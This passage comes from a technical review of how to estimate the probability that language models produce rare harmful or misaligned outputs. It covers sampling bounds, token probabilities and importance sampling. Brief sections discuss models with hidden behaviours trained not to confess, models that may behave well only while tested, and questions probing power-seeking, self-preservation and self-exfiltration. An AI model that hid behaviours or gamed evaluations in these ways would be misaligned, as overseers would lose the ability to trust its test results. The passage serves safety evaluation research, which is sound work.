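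Reisizadeh and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 128. If none of the 200 outputs for a query leaks, the formula gives zero for every k. But by the rule of three, p could still be about 1.5%, and at that rate 128 tries would produce a leak about 85% of the time.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' main experiment used facts about invented authors, which a small Llama model had learned and then supposedly forgotten. After a common unlearning method called NPO, average leakage was 21% with one output and 75% with 128. But a model that had never seen the facts scored 17% with one output and 62% with 128, presumably because some answers are easy to guess and the automatic judge sometimes scores answers too high. Much of the rise with more outputs therefore can't be due to surviving memory. Four other methods, including one they propose, scored below the model that had never seen the facts.

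Leakage also depended on the sampling settings. At temperature 1, it hardly grew with k when top-p was 0.2 but grew steeply when top-p was 1.

### What more outputs per query reveal

Several studies in 2026 varied the number of outputs per query. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compared three outputs per query with 20 to 100 and concluded that testing with few outputs systematically underestimates how often models fail. That can't be right for the average failure rate, because the counting estimate is unbiased for any number of outputs. Three outputs per query should give the same average as 100, apart from chance.

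*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also by Broadwater, gives an example of the supposed gap. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 on a test with three outputs per query, but it failed 19.5% of the time when the same 90 queries were each run 100 times. Under the same scoring rules, the labels from the longer test imply a score of about 0.88. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference from 0.978, so something other than the number of outputs probably differed between the two tests.

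*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, a larger study that Broadwater co-wrote, supports the statistical argument. It ran each of 5,694 queries from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, five times and then 150 times in a separate run. Both runs used a temperature of 0.2.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, 5 outputs per query | 7.50% | 0.63% |
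| Average failure rate, 150 outputs per query | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Queries with at least one failure, 5 outputs | 771 | 84 |
| Queries with at least one failure, 150 outputs | 1,554 | 290 |

The average barely changed, but the number of queries known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 queries that Qwen had passed five times out of five, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the longer run. Some of these failures will be the judge's mistakes, but the pattern is mathematically expected, because the newly found queries fail too rarely to change the average much.

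Conversely, eight of the 84 queries that Gemma failed in the short run produced no failures in the 150 outputs of the longer one. A query with p = 1% would have no failures in 150 outputs 22% of the time, so this result doesn't invalidate the earlier failure.

Both of Broadwater's earlier papers report that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 outputs per query, and one suggests sampling only until they do. This is reasonable for behaviours that occur at least a few per cent of the time, but for much rarer behaviours the estimate may look settled only because it is still zero.

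### Splitting a fixed budget

A tester who can afford T outputs must decide how many queries to use (N) and how many outputs to draw from each (M), with N × M = T. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the variance of an average under such a budget:

Var = (M × V_between + V_within) / T

For failure rates, V_between is the variance of p(x) across queries, and V_within is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), the variance from sampling a single output. Only the first term depends on M, and it grows with M, so the best choice is one output per query and as many queries as possible.

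Suppose that 10% of queries fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 5%. V_between is then 0.0225 and V_within is 0.025. With 1,000 outputs in total, sampling one output for each of 1,000 queries gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while sampling ten for each of 100 queries gives 1.6 percentage points.

This result assumes that more queries are available at no extra cost and that the tester only wants the average.

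A tester who also wants to find the queries that can fail can compromise by testing every query a few times and then concentrating on the suspicious ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* trained a classifier on the five-output results and used it to rank the queries that had not yet failed. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size. Ranking queries by their similarity to ones that had already failed was much simpler and did nearly as well for Qwen, at 24%. Most hidden failures were still outside the top 10%, so a low rank is weak evidence that a query is safe.

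Testers can also choose the next query after each output. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a beta distribution for each query's probability, representing the tester's belief before the test, and updates it after each output. The method then picks the query whose next output should most reduce the uncertainty about how many queries have a probability above a chosen threshold. On two tests of AI agents, it needed 43–44% fewer outputs than spreading them evenly across queries. It offered little advantage on JailbreakBench, because GPT-4o mini responded to nearly all the requests in the same way, leaving few borderline queries to concentrate on. Rare behaviours present a similar difficulty, because showing that a query's probability is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 outputs without the behaviour,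 in whatever order the tester draws them.

Kher and colleagues point out that the bounds used by Scholten and colleagues assume a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who keeps sampling until the Clopper–Pearson interval looks good enough can no longer rely on its 95% coverage. Bayesian updating remains valid when the tester uses earlier results to choose what to sample next, but with few or no hits the estimate depends heavily on the starting distribution.

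### When the outputs are not independent

All of these formulas assume that each output is a fresh draw from the same distribution. A cache can break this assumption by storing the first answer and returning it whenever the same query arrives again. A test script that resets the random seed to the same number before every request can have the same effect. If 1,000 outputs are really 100 different draws with ten copies of each, a test with no hits supports a bound of 3%, not 0.3%. (Many providers also cache their processing of the query to save computation. This is harmless, since the model still samples each answer afresh.)

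Saving the full text of every output makes copies easier to find. The AIR-Bench study compared its short and long runs and found only 181 identical pairs out of 28,470 for Qwen and 11 for Gemma, which is good evidence that the second run had not reused answers from the first. Identical texts can also occur without copying, because at low temperatures a model may independently write the same short refusal many times. A tester who deletes all duplicates will throw away these genuine refusals and overestimate p.

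Silent model updates are harder to detect. If a provider replaces the model halfway through a test and p rises from 0.1% to 3%, the count will give about 1.5%, which is wrong for both versions. The AIR-Bench study used models hosted by an outside company and did not record the exact versions, so an unnoticed update is possible, although the close match between its two average rates makes a large change unlikely. Testers can record the version, spread each query's outputs across the whole test period, and compare the hit rates of the early and late outputs.

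A study also needs a rule for counting requests that return an error instead of an answer. The short Gemma run had 40 such errors among 28,470 outputs, and the study counted them as non-failures. So few errors hardly affect the estimate, but if a provider's filter blocks the worst answers and returns errors, counting those as non-failures means the estimate reflects both the model and the filter.

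## What the probability shows when no sampled output contains the behaviour

A query can be unsafe even if a tester draws 100 outputs from it and finds no failures. For example, query A, with an elicitation probability of 10⁻³, and query B, with one of 10⁻⁷, could both give 100 clean outputs, even though A is ten thousand times as likely to produce a failure on each draw.

| | Query A | Query B |
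|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance that 100 outputs are all clean | 90.5% | 99.999% |
| Expected failures in a million uses | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a million uses | almost 100% | 9.5% |

The 100 clean outputs do not show this difference. For both queries, the rule of three gives the same upper bound of about 3%, which would allow about 30,000 failures in a million uses.

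Clean outputs are also weak evidence about which of the two probabilities a query has. If a tester starts out thinking that 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ are equally likely, 100 clean outputs lower the chance of 10⁻³ only from 50% to 47.5%.

### Where the missing information can come from

The simplest remedy is to draw more outputs. With 3,000 outputs, query A has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and query B has a 0.03% chance. But distinguishing a probability of 10⁻⁷ from one of 10⁻¹⁰ with the same reliability would take about 30 million outputs.

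When sampling finds no harmful output, token probabilities can still help. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use them to prove a lower bound on a query's elicitation probability. Their method searches the tree of possible outputs, favouring branches that seem likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful outputs it finds. The elicitation probability is the sum over all harmful outputs, so a sum over some of them can't exceed it, provided the judge is right about each one.

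In one test on Llama 3.2 3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no failures and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 5.2%, while the tree search gave a proven minimum probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷. For a different query to Phi-4, the proven minimum was only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The second query isn't necessarily safer, because its true probability may be far above that minimum. The judge in both tests was crude, counting any output that contained a listed keyword as a failure.

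Testers can also estimate the probability using a related model. They alter the original model so that it misbehaves more readily, collect the altered model's harmful outputs, and use importance sampling to estimate how often the original would produce them. Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷ for Phi-4 on a query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, compared with 5 × 10⁻¹² on the query about making someone feel inferior. If these estimates are right, a test of 10,000 outputs would find no harmful output for either query at least 99% of the time, even though the first query is nearly 200,000 times as likely to produce one.

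A tester can also use results from similar queries. If most queries of the same kind have probabilities near 10⁻³, a new query that shows no undesired behaviour in 100 samples probably has a similar one. But a particular query may be far from typical of its group.

### Ten thousand outputs per query

The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, published in April 2026, shows how often a query carries a measurable risk of drawing a harmful output even when the model's first answer is harmless. The 313 harmful queries came from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and contained no jailbreaks. Five open models each gave one greedy output per query and then 10,000 outputs at temperature 1, more than 15 million in all. The table gives the share of queries that drew at least one output the judge marked as harmful.

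| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The share rose sixfold for the smallest Llama model and about sixtyfold for Olmo, where the count went from one query to 56. A query that never produced the behaviour in 10,000 outputs could still produce it up to about 300 times in a million uses.

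More sampling also changed the ranking of the models. With few outputs per query, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful output on fewer queries than Qwen, but after about 1,000 outputs per query the order reversed. In a separate comparison on 100 of the queries, with 100 outputs each, Llama gave harmful output on 11% of queries and Qwen on 17%. Llama apparently has more queries with a small probability of harmful output, which only shows up in large samples.

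Llama does not necessarily produce more harmful output overall. Suppose model X fails 10% of the time on 10 queries out of 100 and almost never on the others, while model Y fails 0.1% of the time on all 100. With 10,000 outputs per query, a tester would find failures on 10 of X's queries and on nearly all of Y's. Yet if users send every query equally often, X produces ten times as many failures as Y. A tester therefore needs the average probability to estimate how often failures happen, because the number of queries with at least one failure shows only how widespread the possibility of failure is.

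Some of the failures in the table may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags harmless outputs at the same rate for every query and model, that rate can't be much above 2 in 100,000, because otherwise more than 17.9% of Olmo's queries would have had a hit. Mistakes at that rate could account for up to about two-thirds of Phi-4's 27.1%, but only a small part of Llama 3.1 8B's 74.0%. However, the rate may differ between models, because some write more half-refusals and other borderline text than others.

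A smaller experiment also found that repeated sampling exposed failures that single answers had missed, though the exact share is uncertain because it depended heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 2 7B, an older model. With one answer per request, none succeeded according to any of three automatic judges. With 100 answers per request at temperature 0.8, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% according to a check for missing refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, 50% according to a language model following detailed instructions, and about 42% according to an informal review by hand.

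### How much evidence a clean test carries

Developers often report that a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave before release, found no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change a tester's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the failure rate is p₁, which would be too high, or that it is a lower, acceptable rate p₀. After n independent trials without a failure, the tester multiplies the odds in favour of p₁ by the likelihood ratio:

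Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 would almost rule out p₁. Kaur's main example is a test of 520 queries, the size of the public AdvBench set, with p₁ = 0.1% and p₀ = 0.05%. The ratio is 0.77, so a tester who gave p₁ a 50% chance before the test would still give it a 44% chance afterward.

In Kaur's example, each trial is a different query, and the rate is an average over queries. The same formula applies to repeated outputs from one query, with p₁ and p₀ as possible elicitation probabilities. The next table gives some of Kaur's results. Its last column shows how many clean trials it would take to cut the odds of the stated rate, relative to half that rate, by a factor of ten.

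| Failure rate | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Chance that 10,000 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | under 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 36.8% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 460,514 |

Observing no failures in 520 trials is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.001%. The number of trials needed to distinguish two failure rates depends on both rates. Distinguishing a 0.1% rate from one near zero takes about half as many failure-free trials as distinguishing it from 0.05%.

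Kaur concludes that ordinary tests are adequate for common failures and that developers need other kinds of evidence for very rare ones. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, finding no failures can't halve the odds of any rate below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ relative to half that rate.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 trials and a suspected rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. But both results favour the lower rate here, because at a 1% rate we would expect about five failures. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean test could outweigh a failure that favoured the higher rate. For suspected rates below about 0.13%, a single failure is the stronger evidence, and it favours the higher rate.

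All of these figures assume independent trials. Test sets often contain many variants of the same request, which tend to pass or fail together. If each request has ten variants and the correlation between their results is 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 queries to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones. A clean result also gives no evidence about kinds of query that the test left out, however many trials it included.

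### Why a reference model is needed

Testers need only independent outputs and a reliable judge to put an upper bound on one query's elicitation probability. They often want to claim something broader, such as that a model has no tendency to sabotage code. To support such a claim, they need to know whether their test would have found the tendency if it existed.

Kaur's more general formula replaces the failure rates with two probabilities: q₁, that a trial finds the behaviour in a model that has the problem, and q₀, that it finds the behaviour in an acceptable model. The latter might happen because the judge raises a false alarm or because the model occasionally does produce the behaviour. The likelihood ratio after n clean trials is then [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

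For example, suppose an expert's attempt to provoke sabotage succeeds 90% of the time on problem models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones. One clean attempt, meaning one that provokes no sabotage, cuts the odds that the model is a problem ninefold. A fixed set of queries with success rates of 0.1% on problem models and 0.05% on acceptable ones would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same. But a high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative, because if the expert succeeded 90% of the time on both kinds of model, a clean attempt would leave the odds unchanged.

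Here the whole attempt counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on the replies to earlier ones. Counting the messages separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Testers measure q₁ by running the same test on a reference model known to show the behaviour. If the test exposes sabotage in 18 of 20 attempts on that model, q₁ is about 0.9. If it never does, a clean result on the new model is no evidence that the model lacks the behaviour. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the behaviour in them. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that testers already know to be acceptable.

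The behaviour may also be easier to find in a reference model than in the model under test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and used an AI agent to investigate them. The agent's success depended heavily on the training method. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and training the models not to confess could make them harder still. A q₁ measured on a reference model would be too high if the behaviour were harder to find in the model under test, or if that model recognised the test and behaved well only while it lasted.

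### Whether a one-in-a-million answer matters

An undesired answer with a probability of one in a million matters even though nobody sends the same query a million times. If a million people each send a different query, and each query has a 10⁻⁶ probability of drawing such an answer, the model will fail once on average, just as it would if one such query were sent a million times.

The chance of at least one failure among them is about 63%. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate this chance as 1, but their approximation works only when the expected number of failures is well below one.

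*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* also multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to predict the number of incidents, and describes this as assuming independence. The expected number is the same even if failures are correlated. Independence does matter for the 63% figure, because correlated failures tend to cluster, leaving longer periods without any.

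Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each query is asked once, could be high even when no single query had a high probability of failure. They simulated up to 500,000 uses with queries designed to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information, and measured the chance that some answer would match a specific harmful text.

The objection still holds if only a few queries are likely enough to draw the behaviour to matter. If a service received a million queries a day, of which 1,000 had a 10⁻⁶ probability of drawing the behaviour and the rest 10⁻¹², it would produce the behaviour about once every three years. All 313 queries in the 10,000-output experiment openly asked for something harmful, so their probabilities can't be used as estimates for ordinary traffic.

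It also holds when a single failure does little damage, or when a user needs the model to misbehave reliably. Someone who needs 20 correct answers for a dangerous project gains little from a model that gives each answer only once in a million tries. For this kind of risk, Jones and colleagues use behaviour frequency, which counts only the queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

Finally, the developer's sampling settings may remove the rare answer. Larsen points to temperature 0 for safety-critical applications, and at that setting a harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻⁶ at temperature 1 may never appear. The developer would still need to find the queries whose greedy answer is harmful, since the model would give that answer almost every time.

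## Reading the probability from token probabilities

A tester can calculate the probability of a particular response without sampling. The tester appends the response to the query and runs the model once over the whole text (a forward pass). At each position, the model computes a probability distribution for the next token from the text so far, as it does when generating text. The tester looks up the probability of each token in the response and multiplies these probabilities together.

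Suppose that someone rewords the padlock query, and that the four tokens of "Take a tension wrench" now have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The answer then begins with these words with probability:

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0009 = 9 × 10⁻⁴

A tester who relied on sampling would need about 1,100 outputs on average to see this opening once, and about 111,000 to estimate its probability with a relative error of 10%. The forward pass gives the probability without sampling error, and it works just as well when the probability is one in a trillion.

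Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because the product of several hundred small numbers can round to zero. Model providers therefore offer token probabilities as logarithms, called "logprobs". The natural logarithms of the four probabilities are −4.605, −1.609, −0.693 and −0.105. They add up to about −7.01, and e⁻⁷·⁰¹ is about 0.0009.

The figures above assume temperature 1 and no truncation. At another temperature, the tester has to rescale the whole distribution at each position before looking up the token. With top-k sampling, a single token outside the top k makes the probability of the whole response zero. The product is the probability that an answer starts with the four tokens, whatever follows them. To get the probability that the answer is only those four tokens, the tester multiplies the product by the probability that the model stops after them.

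### Three measures of the same behaviour

Jones and colleagues compared three measures in their experiment on 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, they chose a target sentence containing harmful information and a key word that carried most of it. A model then wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw the information out. The researchers discarded any query that contained the key word, to simulate a user who doesn't know the answer.

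The reworded padlock query can stand in for theirs, with "wrench" as the key word and an invented sampling result.

| Measure | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Take a tension wrench" | One forward pass | 0.0009 |
| Probability of "wrench" after "Take a tension" | The same forward pass | 0.9 |
| Share of outputs that contain "wrench" | 40 of 2,000 sampled outputs | 0.02 |

The first two values come from the same pass and differ by a factor of a thousand, so a reported "elicitation probability" is hard to interpret unless the tester says which measure they used.

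The third measure is the closest to what a tester wants to know, but it takes far more compute. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had drawn the key word. For 10,000 queries, this requires at least a million outputs, compared with 10,000 forward passes for either of the other measures. They therefore used token probabilities in most of their experiments, and ran a smaller experiment with sampling to check that their forecasts still worked.

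### The sentence probability as a lower bound

The sentence probability is a lower bound on p(x), because p(x) also includes the probability of every other wording of the instructions. If every answer that begins "Take a tension wrench" counts as instructions, p(x) is at least 0.0009.

The probability of the exact text is slightly higher than the product of its token probabilities, because the model could write the same words using different tokens and the forward pass scores only one way of splitting the text into tokens.

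The true value may be far above the bound. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for passages that models had memorised from training data. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of continuing with the exact original wording. Two almost identical continuations had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the probability of an exact or near-exact copy was at least 35.8%. For some other passages, the exact wording had a probability of 0 and the near-exact versions had a combined probability above 85%.

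With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens, which is too many to score individually. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which at each step extends every partial continuation with each token that top-k sampling allows, then keeps only the 20 or so most probable results. They then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. For one *Gatsby* passage, this gave a lower bound of about 1%, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 sampled outputs, and took about as much compute as 20 samples.

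This method suits memorised text because most of the probability belongs to wordings close to a single text. For instructions, a search around one target sentence would probably find a much smaller share of the total probability, since two sets of instructions for the same task may have hardly any phrases in common.

A low sentence probability is therefore not evidence that a query is safe. A query could have a sentence probability of 10⁻¹² and still draw differently worded instructions half the time. Sentence probability also falls with length. Ten more tokens at 0.9 each would cut the padlock figure by about two-thirds without making the model any less likely to help. Comparing sentence probabilities between models, or between versions of one model, can mislead in the same way. If further training changes the model's usual phrasing from "Take a tension wrench" to "Grab a tension wrench",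 the probability of the original sentence may fall a thousandfold while p(x) stays the same.

Angell and colleagues call the fixed sentence a "handcrafted" proxy for this reason, and estimate the probability of the whole event from reweighted samples instead.

### What the key-word probability leaves out

The value of 0.9 for "wrench" applies only to answers that begin "Take a tension". The model writes that opening with probability 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. The key-word measure leaves out this factor, so it would still be 0.9 if the model wrote the opening once in a trillion answers.

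The key-word probability can also be too low. A model might mention a wrench in half of its answers but nearly always follow "Take a tension" with "bar". Its key-word probability might then be 0.01, while its sampled rate is 0.5. So the key-word probability alone is neither a lower nor an upper bound on how often the model gives the information. Multiplying it by the probability of the opening gives a lower bound, 0.0009 in the example.

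The measure does have a direct meaning if users can prefill, or write the start of the model's answer themselves. The opening is then part of the query, and 0.9 is the chance that this new query draws "wrench" as the next word. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes users can prefill. Not every service allows this. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, models that don't support prefilling return an error when a request ends with a partial answer.

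I would expect a high key-word probability to reflect knowledge more than willingness, since few words fit after such a specific opening.

Jones and colleagues used this measure to study how many queries exceed thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, because sentence probabilities are usually too small to reach those thresholds. A query that scores above 0.5 on this measure does not necessarily draw the information half the time.

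### Choosing between two letters

For misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues turned the behaviour into a single token. They wrote 41 questions about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation (avoiding being taken offline) and 33 about self-exfiltration (a model copying its weights or other important information elsewhere). Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an update requires a temporary shutdown, and the model can resist or accept it.

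The query consists of a system prompt, the question and the start of an answer, which stops just before the letter of the chosen option. One forward pass gives the probability of each letter, and the elicitation probability is the probability of the misaligned option's letter. This is the exact probability that the model picks that letter after that opening, because there are no alternative wordings to account for.

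Jones and colleagues counted a system prompt as inducing a misaligned action if this probability exceeded 0.5, above which a model that always picks the more likely option would take that action. They also combined the probabilities from ten questions at a time, using the ordinary mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. If a system prompt gives a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.01 on the other nine, the mean is about 0.10, but the geometric mean is 0.016 and the minimum is 0.01. The last two are high only when the tendency shows up across all ten questions.

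Jones and colleagues doubt that these answers predict open-ended behaviour, and there are several reasons to agree. The question supplies the misaligned action, whereas in open-ended use the model would have to think of it and then carry it out, perhaps over many steps. The forced opening also prevents the model from refusing, asking for more information or proposing a third option. A model may also slightly favour the letter A whatever it stands for, which a tester can check by swapping the options.

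It is also debatable whether some of the questions test the trait. In one, a government agency offers the model a choice between analysing data for existing policies and helping to create new ones, and choosing the second counts as power-seeking. A model might choose it because it sounds more useful. The letter probabilities are probably better for comparing system prompts on the same questions than for predicting how often an agent would seize power or resist a shutdown.

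### Why reasoning breaks the shortcut

With a reasoning model, the probability of an answer a depends on the chain of reasoning r before it, so the tester has to sum over every chain the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

One forward pass gives P(a | x, r) for a single chain r. Suppose 99% of chains end in a decision to refuse, after which the target sentence has probability 10⁻⁶, and the other 1% end in a decision to help, after which it has probability 0.05. The overall probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from the rare chains that end in a decision to help. A tester who scored the sentence after one typical chain would get 10⁻⁶, which is 500 times too low.

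Scoring the reasoning and the answer together gives a valid lower bound on the answer's probability, but the bound is too small to be useful. A chain of 2,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a probability below 10⁻⁹¹.

A better approach is to sample many chains and average the sentence's probability across them. This estimate is unbiased, and in the example it needs fewer samples than counting, because a helpful chain appears about once in 100 tries and the sentence about once in 2,000. But 100 chains would include no helpful one 37% of the time, and the tester would again report 10⁻⁶. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their reweighting method to reasoning models, using a judge that reads only the answer, but they tested the method only on models that don't reason first.

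Turning reasoning off makes it possible again to read the probability directly from token probabilities, but the result applies to a different configuration of the model. The multiple-choice method implicitly turns reasoning off, because its forced opening makes the model pick a letter without reasoning first. The undesired behaviour may be more or less likely for users who have reasoning on.

### Which providers offer token probabilities

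Outside testers can no longer get token probabilities from several leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which explains how to call Claude using OpenAI's software, lists requests for token probabilities as ignored. A test script that requests them would therefore receive an ordinary answer without the probabilities or an error message. The interface also doesn't return Claude's reasoning, so a tester couldn't measure the probability of an answer given the reasoning that led to it.

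Google added token probabilities to its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Developers on Google's forum report that the feature has since become unreliable or unavailable on newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt got no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, but still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer quotes an error message stating that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support the feature, which had worked until that day.

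Even a service that returns token probabilities may not let a tester score a chosen sentence. Google's feature returned probabilities only for the token the model had picked and its top alternatives. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. They received probabilities for the sampled tokens, but requests for two or more alternatives often caused server errors. With this kind of access, a tester can look up "Take" only if it is among the listed alternatives, and can't score the second token without prefilling the first. Multiple-choice questions are easier because both answer letters will usually be near the top of the list.

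Anyone can download and run open-weight models such as Llama, so testers can read the probability of every token at every position. They can also compute the probability of a response after any chain of reasoning they choose.

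## Estimating very small probabilities with fewer samples

Counting how often a behaviour appears in sampled outputs covers every wording, but a behaviour with probability p needs about 100/p outputs for a 10% error. A forward pass gives the probability of only one wording, without sampling. Importance sampling combines the two methods. The tester samples from a proposal model, which shows the behaviour more often than the target model (the one under test), then uses token probabilities to weight each output in the target's estimate.

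### Importance sampling

Let P(o | x) be the target model's probability of giving output o to query x, and Q(o | x) the proposal model's. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(o | x) × B(o) over all outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(o | x) changes nothing:

p(x) = Σ Q(o | x) × [P(o | x) / Q(o | x)] × B(o)

This is now an average over outputs drawn from the proposal model. The ratio in square brackets is the output's weight, w(o). The tester draws k outputs from the proposal model and calculates:

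estimate = (1/k) × Σ w(oᵢ) × B(oᵢ)

Each term has a mean of p(x), so their average does too, and the estimate is unbiased for any k. The only condition is that the proposal model can produce every output in which the target could show the behaviour. A proposal model that uses top-k sampling, for example, may never produce some of these outputs, and the estimate then leaves out their contribution to p(x).

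Suppose the target gives one set of padlock instructions with probability 0.03 and the proposal model gives them, word for word, with probability 0.6. The weight is 0.03/0.6 = 0.05. About 60 of 100 outputs from the proposal model will be the instructions, so the estimate is about 60 × 0.05/100 = 0.03. Its relative error is about 8%. Counting would need about 4,850 outputs for the same relative error.

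The ideal proposal model would produce only outputs that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal p(x), and a single output would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from this ideal directly, but it shows that a good proposal model must show the behaviour often and do so through outputs that the target is also likely to produce when it shows the behaviour.

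This is harder for long outputs, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% in the same direction at each of 300 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 380.

### When the proposal model misses a kind of output

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in most runs. Suppose a target model explains the padlock either as plain steps (A) or inside a short story (B), and the proposal model produces A far more often than B.

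| | A: plain steps | B: story |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Proposal probability | 0.45 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Weight | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Expected number in 500 outputs | 225 | 0.05 |

The true elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴. About 95% of runs with 500 outputs contain no story, and their estimates are close to 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 10% too low. A single story adds 0.1/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and raises the estimate to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, about three times the true value. Over many runs, the estimates average 10⁻⁴.

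The usual error calculation doesn't reveal the problem. In a typical run without a story, all the hits have the same weight, so the relative error appears to be 5%. The 95% interval runs from about 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ and excludes the true value. Across runs, the actual relative error is 45%.

Testers often check the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² over the hits. It is about 225 in a run without a story and falls to about 2 when one appears. It therefore warns testers only after a run has found the kind of output that other runs miss.

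In this example, the missing kind accounts for only a tenth of the total. If the two target probabilities were swapped, most runs would give about 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the true value. A single story would raise the estimate to 18 times the true value.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, derive a lower limit on this kind of error:

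relative variance ≥ (ρ²/η − 1)/k

Here ρ is the neglected kind's share of the elicitation probability, and η is the proposal model's probability of producing that kind. With k = 500, the relative error is at least 44% in the original example and at least 400% in the swapped one. Counting 500 ordinary outputs would give a relative error of about 450%, so importance sampling gains almost nothing in the swapped case.

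By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative will be 20 or more times the true value in at most 5% of runs. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound, provided the judge is right about every hit. There is no matching upper bound, because a run can miss any amount of probability.

### Keeping the proposal model close to the target

Angell and colleagues make their proposal model by shifting the target model towards the behaviour by an adjustable amount. A larger shift produces more hits but moves the wording further from the target's, which makes the weights more uneven. They use two techniques to limit this unevenness.

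The first is mixing, in which the proposal model draws each token from a blend of the shifted model's distribution and the target's. Suppose the blend is 80% shifted model and 20% target, and "Take" has a probability of 0.8 in the shifted model and 0.03 in the target. The proposal model then gives "Take" a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.646. Mixing ensures that the proposal model can produce anything the target can. It also limits how much one token can raise the weight, in this case to a factor of 1/0.2 = 5.

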